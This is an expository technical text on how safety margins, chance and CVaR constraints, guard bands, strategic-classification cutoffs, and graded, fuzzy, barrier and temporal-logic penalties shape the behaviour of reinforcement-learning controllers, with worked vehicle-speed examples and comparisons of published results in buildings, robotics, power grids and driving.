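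Liebeskind and colleagues note that allowing a violation above zero would let the multiplier settle, but would replace a limit at every step with a limit on the total. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) describes an MPC controller built on this principle, with a running-average budget for violations that the user sets in kelvin-hours. In an occupied home, violations stayed close to or below the budget.

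### Where the temperature settles

Under either treatment, theory predicts that a heating controller will keep rooms near the cold edge of the comfort band whenever warmth is expensive. The two studies from November 2026 do not test this prediction. They report costs and violations but not the distribution of slack, so clustering in their buildings can only be inferred. The inference is strong for Chen and colleagues' planner, because its cheapest settings often put the predicted temperature exactly on an edge of the band, but much weaker for the learners. In the heat-pump study, the hard version of DDPG used 30 percent more energy than the soft version but reduced violations by only 11 percent. Much of the extra heat may have kept the house further inside the band, the opposite of clustering. A histogram of the room temperature minus the lower limit would show whether it did.

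The closest thing to a direct observation is in an older paper, *Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Le Coz, Nabil and Courtot, 2020). The researchers trained learners to set the temperature of the water that a substation sends to a group of apartments. Their main reward penalized only the distance from a target of 18 °C. When they added an energy cost, the learners held the average indoor temperature constant at the "lowest possible level". The paper mentions this in passing, without figures, to explain why energy was left out of the reward. The learners also chose from fixed steps of half a degree, and an average over apartments can hide rooms that are too cold. The remark is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show how closely the temperature followed the limit.

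## Setting the graded limit back by a margin

Under a hard limit on its intended speed, the noisy vehicle aims at 10 and exceeds it about half the time. Designers usually add a margin to deal with this, grading against a stricter limit than the one that matters. If harm begins at 10, the grader might fail anything above 9.

The learner responds only to the graded limit, so an accurate vehicle now drives at 9 instead of 10. Its speeds cluster as they did before, but around 9. The margin protects against noise and measurement error because an error of less than 1 no longer takes the vehicle past 10.

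A margin doesn't fix a bad proxy either. The one-second time-to-collision rule triggers too late for a car to stop at speeds above about 58 km/h. Adding half a second raises that speed to 86 km/h, so the rule still triggers too late at motorway speeds. A car tailgating a lorry at the same speed satisfies the rule with any margin, because the gap between them isn't closing.

### Sizing a margin to the noise

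A *chance constraint* caps the probability of a violation. Suppose the designer accepts one violation in a thousand. A normally distributed error is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean once in a thousand times, so the highest permitted aim is 10 − 3.09s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The table compares this margin with a fixed margin of 1.

| Noise s | Aim under the chance constraint | Speed given up | Aim with a fixed margin of 1 | Chance of exceeding 10 with the fixed margin |
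|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.45 | 1.55 | 9.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.69 | 0.31 | 9.00 | practically zero |

The fixed margin lowers both vehicles' speed by 1. The noisy vehicle still exceeds the limit 23 times as often as the designer wanted, and the accurate one drives 0.69 slower than it needs to.

These figures assume that the vehicle aims exactly at the graded limit, but under a penalty it already keeps some slack. By the noise formula, with a penalty of 20 and noise of 0.5, it aims 1.18 below the graded limit. If the grader fails speeds above 9, the vehicle aims at 7.82 and exceeds 10 about seven times in a million. A graded limit of 9.63 would be enough to keep the rate of exceeding 10 to one in a thousand. Setting the graded limit back by the full 1.55 would duplicate the 1.18 of slack that the vehicle already keeps.

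The designer also has to decide whether the 0.1 percent applies to each check or to the whole drive. If a drive contains 100 checks with independent errors, a 0.1 percent chance of violation per check means at least one violation in 9.5 percent of drives. Limiting violations to 0.1 percent of drives lowers the aim to 7.87 at noise 0.5.

The factor of 3.09 depends on the errors being normally distributed. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, guarantees at most a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the margin only when the margin is at least 31.6 standard deviations. With that margin, the accurate vehicle would have to aim at 6.84, and the noisy one could not drive at all. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a constraint named after this inequality to cap the probability that an episode's total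 cost exceeds its limit.

If errors are normally distributed, a fairly small further reduction in speed makes violations much rarer. At noise 0.5, cutting the violation rate from 2.3 to 0.1 percent lowers the speed by 0.55, and cutting it to 0.01 percent lowers the speed by another 0.31. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar result for policies trained on recorded data. Under its assumptions, once the margin exceeds the error that can build up over an episode, violations become exponentially rare as the margin grows. It takes about 3,000 test drives without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, so 100 drives without one are weak evidence of a rate that low.

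### Guard bands in measurement

Measurement scientists face the same problem when they inspect products with imperfect instruments. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012). It separates the *tolerance limit* on the true value from the *acceptance limit* on the reading. The gap between them is the *guard band*. Without one, an item whose reading falls right at the limit has about an even chance of being out of tolerance. A common guard band is twice the standard deviation of the measurement error. If errors are normally distributed, an item that passes then has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being out of tolerance.

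That maximum applies to a reading exactly at the acceptance limit. Most products lie further inside the limit, so inspectors can use a smaller margin. In one of the guide's examples, ball bearings may wobble by at most 2 µm. The average bearing wobbles by 1 µm, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.25 µm. An acceptance limit of about 1.7 µm is enough to keep bad bearings that pass inspection to 0.1 percent of production.

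This calculation fails when a learner clusters readings at the acceptance limit. If looser bearings were cheaper to make, and a learner adjusted the machine until every reading was at that limit, about 10 percent of the bearings would be out of tolerance, a hundred times the target. So the designer should size a guard band for readings at the acceptance limit, even if behaviour recorded before training rarely came near it.

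Some guard bands lie outside the limit. The guide describes police who use a radar with a 2 percent standard error and want to be 99.9 percent sure before they fine a driver. Under a limit of 100 km/h, they act only on readings of 107 or more. This protects drivers from unjust fines, but a grader with the same guard band would train a learner to treat 107 as the limit.

When a controller relies on an imperfect sensor, the margin has to cover both execution noise and measurement error. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Suppose the vehicle holds its speedometer reading with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the speedometer's own error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is 0.58, and the margin for a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the limit rises from 1.55 to 1.80. A speedometer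 that always reads 0.3 too low requires a larger margin, because the full 0.3 is added to the original 1.55.

### Tightening the limits of a plan

Model predictive control needs margins because it enforces limits on a machine's predicted behavior, and the actual behavior can drift from the prediction. In *constraint tightening*, the designer works out how far disturbances could push the machine's speed from the plan by each step, then lowers the speed limit for that step by that amount. The machine then stays within the original limit as long as its planned speeds are within the tightened ones.

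Suppose a disturbance can change the vehicle's speed by up to 0.2 per step, and feedback removes half of any deviation at each step. The largest possible deviation is 0.2 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three, and it approaches 0.4. If the graded limit is 10, the planned speed must therefore stay below 9.8, then 9.7, then 9.65, and eventually 9.6. Without feedback, the deviations would add up and the limit on the planned speed would fall by 0.2 at every step, so a long enough plan would run out of permitted speeds. A designer who doesn't want to plan for the worst case can use a chance constraint at each step instead.

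In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) use a related margin to certify a controller after training. They trained the controller with PPO on eight simulated houses in Morocco, with a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C. They then recorded its behaviour and estimated how strongly the next temperature responds to the current temperature, the weather, the control settings and disturbances. They multiplied each sensitivity by the largest gap between neighbouring recorded states and added the results, which gave a margin of 0.997 °C. If every recorded next temperature is at least that far inside the band, between 20.997 and 25.003 °C, the rooms also stay within the band in the states between the recorded ones.

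The paper's headline "safety margin" of 2.003 °C is half the width of the band minus this buffer, so rooms may come closer than two degrees to the limits. To support the condition on recorded temperatures, the paper reports that all zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is weaker than the condition requires. The estimated sensitivities are the largest found in the data, so the response could be steeper in situations the data doesn't cover.

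The certificate's effect on energy use is unknown. An earlier PPO controller used 2.4 percent less energy than a rule-based controller and let at least one zone leave the band in 15.4 percent of time steps, compared with 46.6 percent for the rule-based controller. Ziadi and colleagues retrained PPO for certification with 99 percent of the weight on comfort, but they give no energy figure for that version. They explain that policies with more weight on energy go closer to the edges of the band, which enlarges the buffer.

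### Limiting the worst cases

A chance constraint is itself a crisp rule, because it counts violations and ignores their size. An accurate vehicle could satisfy the 0.1 percent cap by driving at 10 in 999 of every 1,000 drives and at 15 in the other one.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes size into account. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which Tetteh and Fleming used to judge safety, is the CVaR for α = 0.1. For the vehicle that drives at 15 once in a thousand times, the CVaR of speed for α = 0.001 is 15, so a cap of 10 rules this behaviour out. For normally distributed speeds,

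CVaR = aim + s · φ(z)/α,

where z is the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with probability α, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. For α = 0.001 the multiplier of s is 3.37, so the vehicle aims at 8.32 with noise of 0.5 and at 9.66 with noise of 0.1. This is slightly slower than under the chance constraint because CVaR is never smaller than the cutoff of the worst share, known as the *value at risk*. Tangri and Calliess note that people in finance often prefer CVaR because it is a conservative bound that is easier to compute with.

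Whether that caution hurts performance depends on the task. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a target at the lowest cost. A method with a CVaR constraint worked well for avoiding unsafe regions, a task in which few states incur a cost. When every state incurred a cost, the method became so cautious that it often failed to reach the target. By contrast, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reports that its method, which also constrains the tail, had no violations in navigation tasks and sometimes earned more reward than an unconstrained learner.

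The normal formula can also give misleading estimates. Tetteh and Fleming tested a training method that estimates CVaR with this formula on four speed-limit tasks with a cost budget of 25. For two robots, the worst tenth of episodes stayed within budget in every run, but for a one-legged hopper, the worst tenth had an average cost of 180. The method also used the same fixed penalty for all four robots, so the formula may not be the only reason the hopper went over budget.

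### What margins cost in training

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, measured both the violations a margin prevents and the reward it costs. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping average cost per episode below 25. Training ran thousands of copies of the task at once, but each update used only ten steps from each copy, so the software had to estimate the cost of a full episode. Their margin requires

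estimated cost + β + ε ≤ 25.

The first term, β, covers sampling error, so it grows with the variation between copies and shrinks as their number rises. The second term, ε, corrects for copies that start from states reached under older policies. The table gives the average reward over eight runs of constrained policy optimization, a standard method, with average cost in brackets.

| Copies | Point robot, no margin | Point robot, margin | Car, no margin | Car, margin |
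|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 (27.1) | 7.6 (13.9) | 25.1 (28.6) | 18.5 (14.4) |
| 4,000 | 17.3 (26.3) | 13.4 (20.0) | 27.6 (26.9) | 24.4 (18.4) |
| 8,000 | 21.2 (27.0) | 18.8 (21.2) | 32.2 (26.5) | 29.6 (21.1) |

Every average ended slightly above the limit without a margin and below it with one. The margin reduced the point robot's reward by 48 percent with 2,000 copies and 11 percent with 8,000, and the car's by 26 and 8 percent. Better estimates therefore made the loss of reward much smaller. Most of the protection came from β. When Lim and Yoo estimated cost with a critic instead, some averages exceeded 25 despite the margin, which doesn't account for the critic's errors.

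A designer can also choose the margin by hand. Tetteh and Fleming trained robots on budgets of 10 or 5 steps over the speed limit, then judged them against the real budget of 25. With SAC and a budget of 10, the worst tenth of a two-legged runner's episodes had no violations, and the runner's return was 1,693. Their method also avoided violations on this task but returned 2,868, so avoiding violations does not fully explain the lower return. With PPO, none of the budgets they tried brought the runner's worst episodes within 25. They ran each setting only once.

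Pan and colleagues varied the success probability that their method asks for in a hopping task with 10 percent noise on the actions. Between 0.1 and 0.7, the robot usually succeeded at moderate extra cost. From 0.8 to 1.0, the cost rose sharply for little gain. The requested probability was also a poor guide to the actual one, since the robot succeeded in about 94 percent of episodes at a setting of 0.5.

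Some methods change the margin during training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) shows that a larger margin reduces violations but increases the reward lost during learning. Its method shrinks the margin as training goes on.

### Unfair, impossible and outdated margins

A fixed margin is the same for precise and imprecise systems, as the comparison of the two vehicles showed. Scaling the margin to each system's measured noise solves this and rewards precision, but every system then needs enough test runs to measure its noise. Scaling also lets precise systems move closer to the limit, which is a mistake if harm begins before the limit. If harm begins at 9, the designer should first move the limit to 9 and then subtract a margin for noise.

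Even a well-scaled margin rejects some acceptable behaviour. In another OIML example, 90 of every 100 resistors from a machine are within tolerance. With a guard band, inspection rejects nine of the ten bad resistors but also seven good ones. False rejections matter more in a one-off evaluation of a finished system than in training, where the learner can respond by moving further inside the limit.

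Margins can also make a task impossible. According to OIML, if the standard deviation of the measurement error is a quarter of the width of a band, a reading must fall in the central tenth of the band to give 95 percent confidence that the true value is inside. For a comfort band of 20 to 24 °C and an error of 1 °C, the acceptable readings span only 0.4 °C. Lim and Yoo warn that separate margins on several constraints may together restrict learning too much. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, stricter constraints destroyed the reward without making the worst episodes safe.

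An empty passing region shows that the controller or sensor is not precise enough for the limit and the accepted risk. The designer should find this out before training, because a learner given an impossible limit may face an ever-growing penalty, as happened in the heat-pump study.

Finally, a margin goes out of date when the noise changes. If worn brakes double the accurate vehicle's noise from 0.1 to 0.2 while it still aims at 9.69, its chance of exceeding 10 rises from 0.1 percent to 6 percent. Designers can recompute the margin after every retraining or hardware change, or let it adjust during operation. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that tightens the limit on each action's cost in proportion to how far a monitored ratio rises above 1. The method's guarantee depends on how accurately it estimates those costs.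 The certificate for the Moroccan houses likewise applies only to the operating conditions in the data.

### Raising the cutoff against strategic candidates

A margin can also compensate for deliberate changes by the people or systems being graded. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting candidates, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by passing and will make the change if it costs less than 2.

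Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Suppose the school wants families that owned more than 50 books before it published the rule. If admission is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs 0.1, a family will buy just under 20 books to get in. With a cutoff of 50, every family that started with more than 30 books gets in. With a cutoff of 70, families that started with more than 50 buy enough to reach 70, and the others don't find it worthwhile. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, although many of them now cluster at exactly 70 books.

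Hardt and colleagues' algorithm finds such a cutoff from labelled examples. For each possible cutoff, it counts how many candidates the rule would misjudge if everyone made any move with a cost below 2, then picks the cutoff with the fewest errors. It works when the cost of a move depends only on the difference between a number assigned to the new position and one assigned to the old. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable.

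The shift works as intended only if every candidate knows the rule, faces the same costs and is willing to change in response. A qualified family with 60 books that has not heard of the rule, or refuses to buy books for show, is wrongly rejected. If books cost some families twice as much, those that started with between 50 and 60 can't afford to reach 70 and are rejected too. If books cost other families half as much, unqualified ones that started with just over 30 get in. Even a correctly admitted family that started with 51 books spends 1.9 of its gain of 2 on books it did not want.

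Designers never know exactly how much effort gaming takes, so Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam data from a Brazilian social network with deliberately inaccurate assumptions about that effort. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Blends of the two often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well, which suggests that shifting the limit only part of the way can be sensible.

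The model does not fit a speed limit well, because the Jury judges candidates by where they started and gives their moves no value, whereas a vehicle that slows down really is safer. The model fits better when a grader uses a proxy to choose between finished systems, such as a benchmark score for driving planners. Developers can often raise such a score with little effort by training on the benchmark. As the effort per point falls toward zero, the amount by which they can raise the score grows without limit, and the cutoff has to rise with it. The grader then wrongly rejects systems that nobody tuned to the benchmark, such as a planner trained only to imitate careful drivers.

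## Replacing the cutoff by a graded or fuzzy rule

Adding a margin moves the cutoff but leaves the score flat on the passing side, so the learner's behaviour clusters near the new cutoff. A graded rule changes the score gradually with the measured quantity, so moving further to the passing side can raise the score. Depending on its shape, the rule may spread the behaviour out or only move the cluster again.

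### Linear and quadratic charges

Suppose harm starts rising at a speed of 8, and the designer replaces the cutoff at 10 with a penalty on speed above 8. Let b be the points the vehicle earns per unit of speed, which has been 1 so far.

A linear penalty that subtracts w points for each unit of speed above 8 makes 8 the new threshold. As with the linear penalty on speed above 10, the vehicle stays at the threshold if w is larger than b and drives at its top speed of 15 if w is smaller.

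A quadratic charge, (q/2)(x − 8)², starts gently. Just above 8, going slightly faster costs almost nothing, but the cost per extra unit, q(x − 8), grows with speed. The vehicle speeds up until that cost equals the gain:

q(x − 8) = b, so x = 8 + b/q

The table compares the three rules for an accurate vehicle.

| Gain b | Cutoff at 10, penalty 20 | Linear charge from 8, w = 1.5 | Quadratic charge from 8, q = 1 |
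|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Only the quadratic penalty makes a vehicle's speed depend on its gain. Speeds in a fleet with varied gains would spread out between 8 and 10, as would the speeds of a single vehicle whose gain changes with the traffic. A vehicle with a constant gain of 1 would still always drive at 9, so an auditor could find a sharp peak in its speeds there, even though the grader has no cutoff at 9.

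The quadratic charge does not enforce the limit of 10, so a vehicle with a gain of 4 would drive at 12. A designer who needs the limit can keep the penalty for exceeding 10 and add the charge below it. Vehicles with gains above 2 then cluster at 10, and the others spread out below it.

Noise has less effect on where the vehicle aims under the quadratic penalty. With b and q both 1, the vehicle aims at 9.00, to two decimals, whether the noise is 0.5 or 0.1, because upward and downward errors almost cancel in their effect on the slope. Better control therefore no longer brings the vehicle closer to the limit, whereas it did under the cutoff. But a noisy vehicle also no longer keeps extra distance to allow for its errors, and with noise of 0.5 it exceeds 10 about 2.3 percent of the time. If something abrupt happens at 10, such as a tyre losing grip, the designer still needs a margin.

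Training also becomes easier, because even a learner that differentiates the simulator can follow the slope of a penalty. At a speed of 12, the quadratic penalty makes the slope of the reward 1 − 4 = −3, so the vehicle slows down, whereas under the cutoff it accelerated to 15.

### From fuzzy categories to a score

Fuzzy logic lets a designer write graded rules in words. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) lists reward design, value estimation and policy guidance among the common uses of fuzzy logic in robot learning.

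The designer first defines each category with a *membership function*, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a measurement belongs to the category. Suppose "fast" has degree 0 up to a speed of 8 and rises linearly to 1 at 12, and "moderate" is 1 minus "fast". For the gap to the vehicle ahead, "short" has degree 1 up to 10 metres and falls linearly to 0 at 30 metres, and "long" is 1 minus "short". A speed of 10 is then 0.5 fast and 0.5 moderate, and a gap of 15 metres is 0.75 short and 0.25 long.

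Rules then combine the categories. A rule's strength is the degree to which both its conditions hold, which designers usually calculate by multiplying the two degrees or taking the smaller one. With multiplication, the example gives:

| Rule | Strength | Score if the rule fully applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and short gap | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Fast and long gap | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.6 |
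| Moderate and short gap | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Moderate and long gap | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 1 |

The final score is 0.50, the average of the last column weighted by strength. Taking the smaller degree instead of the product would give 0.53.

This method, which assigns a fixed number to each rule, is called *Sugeno* inference. In *Mamdani* inference, each rule's conclusion is itself a fuzzy category, such as "low score". The software caps each conclusion at the rule's strength, overlays the results and takes their centre of mass as the score.

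Fuzzy rules usually share membership functions. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) builds 20 control rules from nine fuzzy categories, and ten of the rules use "fast". Adjusting one membership function can therefore change the result in many situations, so a designer should recheck the whole score after each adjustment.

Gradual wording in a rule doesn't guarantee gradual behaviour. Suppose the vehicle's reward is its speed plus 12 times the fuzzy score. With a gap of 15 metres, the fuzzy score is 0.85 up to a speed of 8, falls to 0.15 at 12 and stays there. Driving at 8 earns 18.2 points and driving at 15, the top speed, earns 16.8, so the vehicle's speed clusters at 8. With a gap of 30 metres or more, driving at 8 earns 20 points and driving at 15 earns 22.2, so the vehicle drives at top speed. The corner at 8, where the score starts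 to fall, acts as a cutoff. The flat stretch above 12 caps the total loss, so the rule works like a fixed penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh.

A smoother membership function removes the corner. If "fast" follows an S-shaped curve made of two parabolas that meet at 10, the curve's slope at 8 is zero. At a gap of 15 metres, the vehicle then settles at a speed of about 8.5, and a small change in its gain shifts that speed slightly.

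Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, tested Mamdani and Sugeno inference on simulated racing drones. Their rules reward high speed far from the next gate and low speed close to it. The Mamdani version gives a smooth reward surface and the Sugeno version a piecewise one. They compared both with a distance-based reward, in five training runs each. On the easy and medium courses, the three rewards did about equally well. On the hard course, which had smaller gates turned by up to 60 degrees, the number of gates passed settled after about 100 rounds of training with the fuzzy rewards and 150 with the distance-based one. The Mamdani version had the highest average success rate, over 90 percent, and varied least between runs. The distance-based reward reached 95 percent in some runs but was much less consistent.

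That is mild evidence for fuzzy rewards in general, but little evidence that fuzziness itself caused the gain. The fuzzy term took speed into account, unlike the distance term it replaced, so the extra information may explain the improvement. All three versions also kept a crisp bonus for passing a gate and a crisp penalty for collisions.

### Flat tops

Many graded rules in common use have a flat top. The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, builds its rewards from a function called *tolerance*. According to *dm_control* (2020), the function returns 1 when a quantity is within given bounds and 0 outside them, unless the designer also sets a "margin". With a margin, the value outside the bounds falls smoothly with distance, along one of seven curves the designer can choose. The margin is the width of this slope. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so averages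 and products of terms do too.

*Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) uses the function with a linear fall to reward a simulated two-legged runner for speed. The speed term rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at a speed of 10 and stays at 1 above that. The grader multiplies it by a term with a hard cutoff, which is 1 when the body's angle is within 0.35 of level and 0 otherwise.

The runner earns nothing by exceeding 10. If the reward subtracted a fixed amount per unit of speed for effort, a runner with a level body would run at exactly 10 when that amount was below 0.1 and stand still when it was above. The ramp helps the learner find the passing region, but once there, the learner has the same incentives as under a crisp rule. The S-shaped comfort score for driving planners had a similar weakness.

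A designer can set the grader so that only zero error earns full marks. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) scores the control of plasma in a fusion device with a "good" and a "bad" value for each error. An error at or below "good" earns 1, and the score decays toward 0 beyond "bad". *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the same kind of curve for the plasma's shape, with "good" at 0 cm and "bad" at 8 cm. By its formula, an error of 1 cm earns 0.82, 4 cm earns 0.37 and 8 cm earns 0.1, so any reduction in error raises the score. If "good" were 2 cm, the controller would gain nothing by reducing an error of 2 cm. Training episodes still have a hard cutoff and end when the error exceeds 16 cm.

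Combining several graded scores can create new incentives. Tracey and colleagues use a weighted average in which a component with score x counts in proportion to e^(αx). With a strongly negative α, the worst component dominates, so the controller cannot make up for a bad plasma position with an accurate current. The DIII-D controller uses α = −5. With equal weights, components of 0.9 and 0.3 then combine to 0.33, where a plain average would give 0.6. But if the better component falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the combined score rises to 0.35, because the worse component loses enough of its share of the weight to more than offset the decline. This follows from the formula, and neither paper reports a controller that exploited it. A designer can check for such effects before training by improving each component in turn and confirming that the total never falls, a test that a plain minimum passes.

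### Slack as the score

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always stay below 10 and eventually reach the gate". Each rule has a *robustness* score as well as a true-or-false verdict. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the score for a simple limit as the slack, which is negative when the limit is broken. To combine rules, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" the largest.

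Suppose the vehicle drives at 8, 9.5 and 9, so its slack under a limit of 10 is 2, 0.5 and 1. "Always below 10" then has a robustness of 0.5, the smallest of these. If the vehicle had to come within 1 metre of a gate and its closest approach was 0.7 metres, "eventually reach the gate" has a robustness of 0.3. The rule requiring both scores 0.3, the lower of the two. Speed and distance have different units, so the designer has to decide how much slack in speed counts the same as a metre of slack in distance.

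Adding this score to a reward for speed can produce extreme behaviour. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 point per unit of speed plus w points per unit of slack under the limit of 10. If w is below 1, it drives at 15. If w is above 1, it stops, because the score keeps rising however slow the vehicle already is. The designer needs either to cap the slack that counts, which creates a corner in the score, or to make each further unit of slack worth less.

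Taking the minimum over time creates another flat region. In the example, only the moment when the vehicle reaches 9.5 determines the speed rule's score. The vehicle could drive at 9.5 throughout without lowering that score, and it will if it earns points for speed. An auditor who logs only the smallest slack in each episode would see no change, although average slack would have fallen from 1.17 to 0.5.

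Training on robustness is also technically awkward, because the score depends on the whole episode. After speeds of 8 and 9.5, the final robustness of "always below 10" is at most 0.5, and any later speed above 9.5 would lower it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles unfinished episodes with an interval that contains every value the final score could still take. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) instead give the learner a compact memory of the relevant history, and rewards that depend only on the current state and that memory. Their policies satisfied the rules more often, and with higher robustness, than policies trained by existing methods that use robustness as the reward.

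### Three shapes of voltage penalty

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared differently shaped voltage penalties in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. They trained learners to control solar-panel inverters, which can raise or lower the local voltage by producing or absorbing *reactive power*. The voltage has to stay within 5 percent of its nominal value. The reward subtracts a voltage penalty and, because reactive power adds to losses in the network, 0.1 times the average amount of reactive power used.

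The researchers tried three penalties:

- *L1* grows in proportion to the distance from the nominal voltage.
- *L2* grows with the square of that distance.
- *Bowl*, their own design, is steep outside the permitted band and flattens out toward the nominal voltage.

L1 is a linear penalty with its corner at the nominal voltage. It keeps its full slope inside the band, so a learner may use reactive power to correct a voltage that is already acceptable. L2 reduces this waste, but Wang and colleagues expected it to guide learners back into the band too slowly.

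Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods with each shape and compared the median results. On the smallest network, with 33 connection points (buses) and 6 learners, they judged L1 the best choice. On the 141-bus network, with 22 learners, L1 kept voltages within the band most often but had the highest power loss, and they preferred Bowl. L2 was the worst on these two networks, but on the largest, with 322 buses and 38 learners, it had the best voltage control and the lowest loss. They suggest that gentler slopes make it easier for many learners to adapt to one another, but they did not test this.

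In *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same three shapes on the same networks but ranked them differently, with L1 best in most of their experiments. On the 141-bus network they set the weight on reactive power to 0.01, a tenth of the 2021 value, which reduced their learners' penalty for wasting it. They also used different training methods. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement, so a designer should test shapes on the system in question, with the final weights. Neither reports how voltages were distributed within the band, which would show whether L1 pulls them to the nominal value.

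### Barriers inside the limit

A *barrier* penalty starts while the learner is still within the limit and grows steeply as the slack shrinks. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, whose speed limits came up earlier, uses a logarithmic barrier:

penalty = −(1/τ) · ln(slack)

The parameter τ sets how sharp the barrier is. The penalty grows at a rate of 1/(τ · slack) per unit of slack lost, so a vehicle with gain b settles at a slack of 1/(b·τ). With τ = 4, vehicles with gains of 0.5, 1 and 2 would drive at 9.5, 9.75 and about 9.88. These speeds differ, as they do under the quadratic charge, but by much less.

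A pure logarithm would become infinitely steep at the limit and make training unstable. The method therefore replaces the curve with a straight line of slope τ once the slack falls to 1/τ², and this line continues past the limit. A learner that gains more than τ for each unit it moves past the limit would cross it despite the barrier.

The method applies the barrier to the average cost of an episode, not to the speed at each moment. The table compares the method with IPO, an earlier logarithmic-barrier method, on four simulated robots. Figures are averages over six runs, with the return in brackets.

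| Robot | Cost limit | Preemptive penalty | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 (1,342) | 247 (1,096) |
| Walker | 333 | 313 (3,572) | 344 (3,138) |
| Ant | 465 | 449 (3,752) | 505 (3,966) |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 432 (3,747) | 476 (3,835) |

With the preemptive penalty, average cost ended 3 to 6 percent below the limit on every robot, which is consistent with a barrier that leaves a little slack. IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. The difference cannot be attributed to the barrier alone, because the new method also rewards exploration near the limit. EPO, another method in the comparison, stayed below all four limits with an adaptive penalty, but its returns were lower.

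*Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) used a barrier that is infinite at the limit itself. The learner disconnects some customers after a short circuit so that voltages recover to 80 percent of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds. In a simulated fault, a learner with the standard reward missed the 0.5-second deadline at three of the four monitored locations and the 1.5-second deadline at two. With the barrier added, voltages at all four locations recovered in time. The learner with the barrier also did better on a fault at a location that training had not included.

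Vu and colleagues use the barrier 1/(voltage − limit)², which is just as high slightly below the limit as slightly above it, and falls as the voltage drops further. Once the voltage is too low, the barrier on its own rewards lowering it further, though their reward includes a separate penalty for low voltage that works against this. Because a simulation advances in steps, the voltage can jump across the limit without landing on the peak, even though they argue that a learner will never cross an infinitely high barrier. The straight-line extension in the preemptive method avoids rewarding larger violations because its penalty keeps rising beyond the limit.

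### A gate with a graded score behind it

A designer can keep the crisp verdict and grade the behaviour on each side of it. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, did this for a driving planner on NAVSIM. Their reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P

F is 1 if the plan has no at-fault collision, stays in the drivable area and passes the time-to-collision rule, and 0 otherwise. S is a continuous safety score from 0 to 1. It combines the time of the first violation with the smallest margin to obstacles, to the time-to-collision limit and to the edge of the road. P is progress. A plan that breaks a rule earns only S, which is at most 1, while a plan that breaks none earns between 2 and 2.75. Progress therefore cannot make up for a violation, but a near miss still earns more than a bad crash, and a wide margin earns more than a thin one.

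Sun and colleagues trained the same starting planner with this reward and with the official score, PDMS.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time-to-collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Official score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

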